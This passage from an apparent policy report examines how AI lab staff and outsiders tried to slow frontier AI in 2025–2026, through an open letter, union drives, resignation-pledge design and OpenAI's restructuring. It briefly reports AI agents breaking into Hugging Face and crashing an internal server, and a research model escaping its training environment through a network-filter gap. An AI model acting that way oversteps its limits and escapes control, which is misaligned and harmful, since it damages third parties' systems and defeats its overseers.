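Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought this breadth had made the letter too vague. He complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents to one reader and human extinction to another. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.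 He is probably right, but the vaguer wording means nobody can tell from the list how many signatories would support a particular delay.

The first people on the list included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Amodei and several of his co-founders. A junior researcher who saw her company's chief scientist there could be fairly sure that signing would not end her career. In Granovetter's model, every signature counts equally towards the next person's threshold, but here a few senior signatures probably had more influence than a hundred ordinary ones.

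The share of signers who withhold their names is a rough guide to how risky they think a letter is. In late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees wrote anonymously to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, that the company's AI plans would do "staggering damage" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). The four signers of *A Right to Warn* (2024) who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. About half of the signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* did the same, compared with 24% of those on the first day's list for *Pacing the Frontier*. The comparison is loose because organisers set different rules, but employees seem to withhold their names more often when they are criticising their own employer.

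The managers had also helped to write the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had contributed to its wording, according to Axios. OpenAI endorsed the letter but put off any slowdown to "some point in the future". In June, Anthropic had published its own call for a way to pause.

When asked for comment, Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society", Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was hostile, and on the day his chief scientist signed, he described the rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

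### Asking a government instead of an employer

In 2018, Google employees asked their CEO, Sundar Pichai, for something he could do but didn't want to. They had leverage because he needed them to come to work. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the U.S. government for something that the signatories' own employers wanted or could accept. That made signing much safer, but it left the signatories with little leverage, because a thousand AI researchers can't threaten to stop working for a government that doesn't employ them.

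A commenter on Mowshowitz's post similarly argued that letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023. He did not expect this one to persuade a government that rejects international control of AI. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that politicians know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a public warning from credible people helps them justify acting.

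Other critics asked why the companies needed a government at all. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. This is unfair to the ordinary signatories, because a staff engineer cannot stop OpenAI, but it is fairer to Amodei, who can at least delay a model. He argues that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same problem about countries, asking why China would wait if American companies slowed down.

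John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. On this view, the statement could help even if Washington did not act, because its main readers were other companies' executives, who could now see that their rivals' chief scientists were also worried.

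### After the letter

A week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The news frightened many people in the industry and probably led more of them to sign the letter. It also gave OpenAI a direct reason to slow down, so the letter may have contributed nothing to a pause that came after it.

OpenAI's pauses fit that explanation well. The day after publication, Mowshowitz was already citing a podcast in which Altman said OpenAI had partly halted its work. On 18 August the company announced that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

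Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. Nolan had reported in July that those rules already committed the company to pause development at that level until it had better controls.

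On 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters. OpenAI again paused the training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A specific breach prompted each pause, and each ended, at least in part, once OpenAI had tightened its security. Neither pause required action by a rival or a government, whereas the signatories had asked for a way to slow every company at once.

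The letter had more effect on what people said. On 3 September the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. In Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, they wrote of the need to "pace the frontier", the signatories' phrase from July, but attributed the urgency to the recent hacking incidents.

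About a week later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links his change of tone to security disclosures, resignations and warnings from former researchers. Jacob Coxon, one of those who resigned, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July as an Anthropic employee. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Coxon's departure and the warning he posted online brought safety concerns into the mainstream.

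Amodei (2026) took the title of his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from a phrase in the letter, which he also linked to. But he gave two other reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

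He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

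The letter may have persuaded Amodei that he wouldn't be alone if he said AI was dangerous. It can hardly have persuaded him of the danger itself, since he had signed it. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown has to worry that rivals will mock him and hire away his staff, but by September Amodei had seen 350 people at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, sign on to a similar idea.

The signatories had addressed Washington, which was much less receptive. President Trump dismissed the executives' calls on 14 September and described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Members of Congress had several bills, but the letter had not prompted them. Representative Ted Lieu, for instance, tied the letter to his AI Kill Switch Act, which he had introduced five days before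 the letter came out.

On 29 September, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that they agreed to four layers of checks, including an independent evaluator and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might one day help the two governments coordinate a slowdown, but it is much more limited than the tools that the open-letter signatories requested.

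The November elections improved the chances of a law without making one likely. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such a law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules for pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Amodei still rejected a full pause, and some safety experts told Common Dreams that his plan would not stop the most dangerous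 advances.

He also described a quieter way for staff to influence several companies. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Even so, losing candidates gives a company a reason to respond that a petition does not.

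Anthropic's decision to delay the start of training its next model from November to January is the best candidate for a slowdown that the letter encouraged. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the decision, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The 546 Anthropic employees who signed in July may have made the delay easier for him to defend, but he had been calling for more caution himself and did not need to be forced into it. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

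## Could a union or a joint pledge to resign slow a company down?

Employees who sign an open letter still come to work, so a company that ignores the letter loses nothing straight away. A threat to stop working is harder to ignore. Employees can form a union and strike, or they can promise one another to resign if the company does something they have agreed not to accept. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office have chosen to unionise, though their dispute with Google is about military contracts, not how fast it develops AI.

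### DeepMind's union campaign

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a letter of opposition signed by more than 600 employees. About a week later, the Communication Workers Union announced that its members at DeepMind had voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that DeepMind's other employees had no vote. The result is therefore poor evidence of what those employees wanted.

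The CWU and another union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 London staff. They wanted Google to stop letting the American and Israeli militaries use its AI, and to restore the pledge against AI weapons and surveillance that it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds.

None of these demands would slow AI development directly, but the right to refuse could slow it if enough people refused. Suppose 50 people are preparing a model for release. If five refuse, a manager can borrow five from another team, but if 35 refuse, the release will probably be delayed. The right would also make people willing to refuse with fewer others joining them, because they would keep their jobs and shares.

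The unions gave management ten working days to answer. On 19 May Google turned them down but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. A spokesperson described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), but left out everything the staff had campaigned about.

Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that Google's offer of talks opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, and so delayed any attempt to force recognition. The unions could hardly refuse, because under the rules in the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, a union that rejects an employer's timely offer of Acas talks cannot then ask the committee to order recognition. The Communication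 Workers Union welcomed the talks and expected a formal ballot within months, according to its *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

That ballot had not yet taken place by 1 December. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 people will be able to vote and that the unions will win if "yes" votes outnumber "no" votes. The organisers hope more than half of the staff will take part. Her account relies on union supporters, two of them anonymous, who have reason to sound confident.

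A change in the law has made it easier for a union to win recognition. Until April 2026, a union needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of the whole group, which would have meant 480 people at DeepMind. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* confirms that a simple majority of votes is now enough, so if 700 of the 1,200 people vote, 351 can win recognition for the whole group.

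Union supporters at DeepMind could still lose a recognition vote heavily. In November 2026 the British staff of Rockstar, which makes the Grand Theft Auto video games, voted against recognising a union, with 75.3% of votes against on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Pooran, in *GTA developer Rockstar's UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. Rockstar's staff had different grievances and had just finished a very successful game, so the result doesn't predict how DeepMind's staff would vote. But it does show that a union's members can hold very different views from the rest of the workforce.

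DeepMind's lawyers argue that a recognised union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. They are largely right about what the law can compel. Google could agree to discuss more, and refusing would be more awkward if most of the London office had voted for the union. Google has made smaller concessions. In November a third union, Prospect, won an agreement that lets it speak to Google's employees across Britain (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement doesn't give Prospect the right to bargain for them.

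### Research strikes

Some DeepMind staff have also considered "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes the idea as part of a campaign across DeepMind's offices worldwide.

A research strike would slow the next model even if managers conceded nothing, whereas a petition works only if it changes their minds. A secret strike would also be hard to punish, because research often fails, and managers couldn't tell whether a scientist with no useful result after six weeks was on strike or stuck. But her colleagues couldn't tell either, so the strike would not spread if they would join only after seeing others do so. Colleagues could see an open strike, but it would also reveal the strikers to managers, and in Britain it would need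 a ballot to be lawful.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who helped to organise the union, tried something like this alone. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working and used up her sick leave and holiday, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She worked on helping electricity grids route power, so her absence could not have held up Gemini. She resigned in October, saying, "We should have gone on strike this year." She did not claim to Steinhorn that a strike was close.

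### What a resignation pledge would contain

Staff without a union could sign a pledge to resign if the company crossed a stated line. In 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board had acted. A pledge would be in place beforehand, so executives could take it into account while deciding.

The pledge needs a clear trigger. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon deal. He resigned in June after it did, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Anyone can check whether a company has signed a contract, but staff who pledged to resign "if the company moves recklessly fast" could disagree about whether it had. A better trigger for speed would be something like "the company uses a new model to help train its successor before an outside evaluator has published a report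 on it".

Somebody also has to judge whether the company has crossed the line. If the signers decide for themselves, those with the most to lose will find reasons why it hasn't. They could appoint a panel of three outsiders in advance and agree to accept a majority decision. The panel would need facts, though, and staff who supplied them could be breaking their confidentiality agreements. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit could help if they were free to publish what they found.

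Signatures should stay secret until there are enough of them, because a company that learned the first 20 names could pressure those people. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built a system that works this way for survivors of sexual assault. A survivor submits an encrypted record naming her attacker, and nobody can read it until another survivor names the same person. The method resembles hiding a key in the position of a line on a graph. Each record contains one point. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one record reveals nothing, but two points determine the line and reveal the key. Organisers who wanted 500 signatures could use a curve that takes 500 points to determine.

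If a pledge reveals its signers' names once enough people have signed, a company could expose them early by adding false signatures, so the organisers would have to check that each signer worked there. Under British union law, when an employer doubts a union's membership figures, an official of the Central Arbitration Committee compares the union's list with the employer's and reports only the numbers. A law firm could do the same for a pledge, which would be simpler. Executives would learn that, say, 500 people had signed, but would see the names only if the signers resigned.

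The last part is support for those who leave. Microsoft offered this to OpenAI's staff in 2023, but a rival would gain from the damage to the company and might encourage people to resign over minor issues. A charitable fund would be more trustworthy, and could pay for lawyers, compensate people for some of the shares they lost, and help those on visas find a new sponsor before they lost the right to stay. A nonprofit research institute could hire some of the people who leave, but it would need real work for them to do, and it is difficult to plan for several hundred researchers who may never arrive.

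### Promises that bind only if others sign

A pledge to resign that takes effect only when 500 people have signed is an assurance contract. An employee can sign it on the first day, and if only 60 people sign, she doesn't have to resign.

If everybody expects too few people to sign an assurance contract, signing seems pointless, and even a small fear of exposure is enough to stop people. To remedy this, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) that the organiser pay the signers if the contract fails.

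Suppose ten researchers each value an outside safety test at $20,000, and the test costs $100,000. Each is asked to promise $10,000, which she pays only if all ten sign. If anyone refuses, a backer gives each signer $500. A researcher who signs gains $10,000 if the other nine also sign, and $500 if any of them refuses. If she doesn't sign, she gets nothing. Signing is therefore better for each researcher whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the backer pays nothing.

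The argument is weaker when the contract doesn't need everyone to sign. If eight signatures are enough, at $12,500 each, a researcher who thinks eight others will sign does better by staying out and getting the test for free. The $500 still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, but some people may hold back, hoping that enough others will sign.

### What one engineer stands to lose

The engineer from the start of this report, who had 10,000 unvested shares, would forfeit $830,000 if she resigned when shares were worth $83 each. Suppose a new employer would give her shares worth $430,000, leaving her $400,000 worse off. Suppose also that she would pay $200,000 for a six-month delay, mostly out of concern for other people. If the company agrees to the delay, she keeps her job, but if it refuses, she resigns and loses $400,000.

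The table uses invented chances that a company with about 5,000 staff would give way.

| Signers | Chance the company yields | Her expected gain | Her expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 | $360,000 | −$340,000 |
| 300 | 40% | $80,000 | $240,000 | −$160,000 |
| 500 | 70% | $140,000 | $120,000 | +$20,000 |
| 800 | 90% | $180,000 | $40,000 | +$140,000 |

Her possible loss is twice her possible gain, so she breaks even when the chance of success is two in three. If the chance rises steadily between the rows, it reaches that level at about 480 signers. A pledge that took effect at 500 signatures would therefore be safe for her to sign, because she would lose nothing if it fell short and would come out slightly ahead on average if hers were the 500th.

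But if 600 colleagues have already signed, her signature raises the chance of success by only about 0.07 percentage points, which is worth $133 to her, and exposes her to an expected loss of about $93,000. A purely calculating engineer would let the other 600 take the risk. The organisers could reduce this temptation by hiding the running total or closing the list at 500. They could also approach a small team that the company cannot easily replace and require every member to sign, which is where Tabarrok's contract works best.

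Paying the signers if the pledge failed would be fairly cheap for a backer. At $1,000 a person, he would owe at most $499,000. The payment might attract people who expected the list to fall short and had no intention of resigning. A court would be unlikely to make them leave, so the organisers could ask each signer for a deposit, which she would lose if she broke her promise.

Financially supporting people who resign costs far more but does more to make signing worth the risk. If a fund promised to cover half of the engineer's loss, she would break even at a 50% chance of success, which corresponds to about 370 signers. To cover 500 people with losses like hers, the fund would need $100 million, though it would spend the money only if the company refused to give way.

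### How a stock market listing changes the sum

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 when they began trading in November. At that price the engineer's unvested shares are worth $1,115,000, and if the new employer's offer stays the same, resigning costs her $685,000. She now needs a 77% chance of success, or about 610 signers.

The listing also lets her sell the shares she already owns. Her 6,000 vested shares are worth $669,000 before tax. If having that money made each further dollar matter half as much to her, she would break even at a 63% chance, or about 450 signers, ignoring any shares that vest in the meantime. But the limits on early sales would let her sell only about 600 shares on the first day, and she must wait until as late as mid-May 2027 to sell the rest. Until then, she faces the higher cost of resigning without most of the cash that would make it bearable.

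A pledge also creates a legal risk if the company's shares are publicly traded. A signer who knew that 500 colleagues might soon resign, and sold her shares before investors found out, could be accused of insider trading. But if the pledge became public, the share price would fall, and some outside shareholders might press the executives to settle.

### Keeping to the letter of the pledge

A company facing a pledge would look for ways to continue without triggering it. If staff promised to resign over the release of a model with a "Critical" safety rating, executives could rate it one level lower. They could also keep the model inside the company and use it to build the next one. Broader wording in the pledge rules out some of these workarounds but leaves more for the judges to decide.

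It is also hard to decide how serious the trigger for resigning should be. Hardly anyone will give up $400,000 because a model misbehaved in a test, so executives would not believe a pledge to resign over that. Nearly everyone would resign if a model escaped and caused deaths, but resignations may then come too late to help. The most useful triggers are early steps that a company can still reverse, such as starting a training run before the agreed tests, but these are also the steps that the fewest people would resign over.

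### Who remains after people resign

Resigning removes the people who object from the company. The union lost one of its organisers when Liguori left DeepMind, and the company lost a safety researcher when Turner left. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system, and Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, also quit in 2026 over Google's military work. Google was still defending its public-sector contracts in October, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026). These people left one at a time over about five months, so Google never had to deal with them as a group.

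Their departures achieved something smaller. DeepMind's British contracts barred researchers from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Kirsch said he had raised this formally in September without result. On 21 October he published the clause and Liguori described it to the BBC. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against leavers, and by 3 November Google had removed the lifelong ban from new contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn reports that the company now wants to amend existing contracts too. Google lost little by giving up a clause that was embarrassing to defend, and it would lose far more by delaying Gemini for six months.

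The main advantage of a pledge over separate resignations is that nobody leaves if the company gives way. If the company refuses, the same objection applies on a larger scale, because 500 of its more cautious employees leave at once and their replacements probably won't mind the pace. Signers should therefore want a threshold high enough that losing so many people would itself slow the company down, since leaving makes sense only in that case.

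### Replacing people with people, and with AI

Whether a union or pledge could slow a company down depends on who signs. The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind's researchers are so scarce that the company has avoided layoffs for years. Google employees had told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position since 2018. Both can be true, since a company may lay off hundreds of people while competing hard for a few dozen. Fifty people who know how to run the largest training jobs might worry executives more than 500 from across the company, and the table above doesn't account for this difference. Google also has about a dozen DeepMind offices in Europe and North America, so it could move some work away from London.

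AI may change the balance of power more than recruitment does. Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that researchers are among the most powerful workers in the world but spend their days making themselves unnecessary. Claude was already making about 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, which gives some support to this view. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March.

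These figures do not mean that OpenAI could do without 46% of its researchers, because people still choose the tasks, check the results and do the work that takes longer than an afternoon. Liguori told Steinhorn that companies cannot withstand strikes because their models need constant maintenance. OpenAI's figures suggest that this depends on the job. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to customers. A walkout by the engineers who write that code would therefore be harder to cover than one by the people who monitor training.

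Automation also means that more people have to walk out to delay a project. If a project needs 100 people and 30 leave, it falls behind. If agents take over half of the work, the company can lose 50 people and still finish on time. In the engineer's case, suppose automation cut the 500 signers' chance of success from 70% to 50%. At the original share price, she would go from an expected gain of $20,000 to an expected loss of $100,000, and she would no longer sign.

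DeepMind's organisers gave Steinhorn a similar reason for acting now, before companies can claim that AI could replace researchers too. The organisers may get only one attempt, because a union that loses a statutory recognition ballot cannot apply again for the same group of workers for three years.

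## How did former staff and outsiders change OpenAI's restructuring?

The people who opposed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 mainly had to persuade two public officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whereas a union or a resignation pledge needs hundreds of employees. OpenAI had planned to free its business from its nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, and in October it accepted 20 conditions on a new one. Former employees argued against the original plan in public, while current staff mostly kept quiet.

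### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit controlled the company it created in 2019 to raise money. That control is why the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Altman in 2023. The company capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

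On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering turning the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and spend the money on charity. OpenAI argued that the company's success would leave the nonprofit better funded. But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business under this plan. The nonprofit's directors could put its mission ahead of profit, while directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two.

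### Who objected

Two of the opponents were business rivals. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2024. The News International reported in December 2024 that Meta had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. Both stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money, which made their concern for its charitable mission easy to doubt.

Criticism from former employees was harder to dismiss. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy work, warned that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the company might give it too much freedom to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He also asked who would hold the voting rights.

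On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's case to accept an amicus brief, which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed for them. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to it, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They argued that OpenAI's nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). The judge refused the brief because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions, but the press had already reported its contents.

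The twelve could speak more freely than a year earlier, because OpenAI had released most former employees from its ban on criticizing the company in May 2024. Current employees still depended on OpenAI for their salaries and unvested equity, and a failed restructuring could have lowered the value of that equity.

Less than two weeks after the brief, a wider group addressed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Lessig signed it too, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell and Stuart Russell, according to Fortune. The signatories urged the two officials to make OpenAI explain how the plan would serve its charitable purpose. They pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important, and asked why the company was treating them as obstacles a year later. They also sent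 the letter to the nonprofit's directors, who had a legal duty to pursue its mission.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 Californian charities, unions and civic groups, instead wanted an independent charity to control the billions of dollars that OpenAI held for the public's benefit. Opponents also petitioned Bonta to investigate the company. OpenAI (2025) replied to him on 15 May that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Musk was making some of the same arguments in court.

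These campaigns had no single leader. Lessig was involved in both the former employees' brief and the open letter, and Musk's lawsuit gave the former employees a case in which to file their brief. The researchers worried about dangerous AI and the charities about public money, but both groups could ask the same officials to keep the nonprofit in charge, even if they disagreed about how fast OpenAI should build its models.

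### Why OpenAI backed down

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, although the company would still become a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, 2025). Altman told employees that the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office attributes it to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition describes itself as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

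Unlike the campaigners, either official could have asked a court to stop the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and Bonta supervises charitable assets held in California. Investors would have been reluctant to pay billions of dollars for shares in a company that a state might force to reorganise again.

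The dates suggest that the campaigners strengthened investigations that were already under way. News of OpenAI's plans led Jennings to begin hers on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees filed their brief. Bonta's also began well before the brief, since it had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). An official who obstructs one of the most valuable companies in the state can expect complaints about lost jobs and taxes, and support from former insiders, famous scientists and local charities probably made those complaints easier to withstand.

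Investors had set a deadline to make OpenAI hurry, but it also strengthened the officials' position. SoftBank would halve its planned investment if the restructuring was late, so an attorney general could cost OpenAI billions of dollars just by asking more questions. Jennings hired her own lawyers and financial advisers and took more than a year.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In late October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, in exchange for the conditions.

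| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit | Nonprofit no longer oversees the business | Nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Everything above the caps | Shares, amount undecided | About 26% of the company |
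| Safety decisions | Nonprofit's board has the last word | No special rule announced | Directors may consider only the mission |

The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. By December 2026 the foundation was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*.

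Whether the foundation got a good price for giving up the caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times, limiting their returns to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the old terms could leave the foundation with nothing, while a 26% stake would give it $130 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would get $1.3 trillion instead of the $4 trillion it would have received under the old terms. In this simplified example, the foundation is better off with the shares unless payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion. Removing the caps also lets investors profit from even the most extreme success, which gives them more reason to want OpenAI to win the race.

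The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with a few exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.

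On safety and security matters, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Suppose testers find that a new model can help people break into hospital computers, and that fixing it would take three months and cost $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would violate the company's charter if they did.

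The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

### Is the foundation's control real?

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would really control the company. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* described the nonprofit as "nominally in control" and quoted experts who saw many ways for the company to end up in charge. The critics' best argument is that the two boards are nearly identical. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the settlement's first year. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed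 in September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for adding a second independent director. Altman, who sits on both boards, has stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI.

The committee has nevertheless slowed OpenAI down. Kolter testified at Musk's trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), whose campaigners now monitor the settlement, found this encouraging, but they do not know when the delays happened or what prompted them. If some came before October 2025, the settlement preserved a check that already worked.

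The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much less encouraging. On 27 June OpenAI staff traced suspicious behaviour by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched the server and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

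The settlement does not prevent the foundation from hiring such people. The company must supply the staff and technology the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Its directors could therefore demand a team of engineers to oversee OpenAI's tests, but as far as the public can tell, they have not.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries that the foundation has too much power. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says its directors are hardly more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in 2023, and that future directors could again harm investors. He expects nothing drastic from the current directors, who he says Altman chose. His view is compatible with the charities' complaint, because the foundation can legally replace the company's directors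 or stop a release, but its own directors have little wish to confront the company, and neither staff nor the public can vote them out.

Still, the December 2024 plan would have removed the power as well. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on that plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That seems fair, because the campaigners preserved a way to slow OpenAI but did not get control over who uses it.

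### Two lawsuits and a stock market listing

Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026). Months later, Musk had not filed a formal appeal, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were continuing alongside mediation, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

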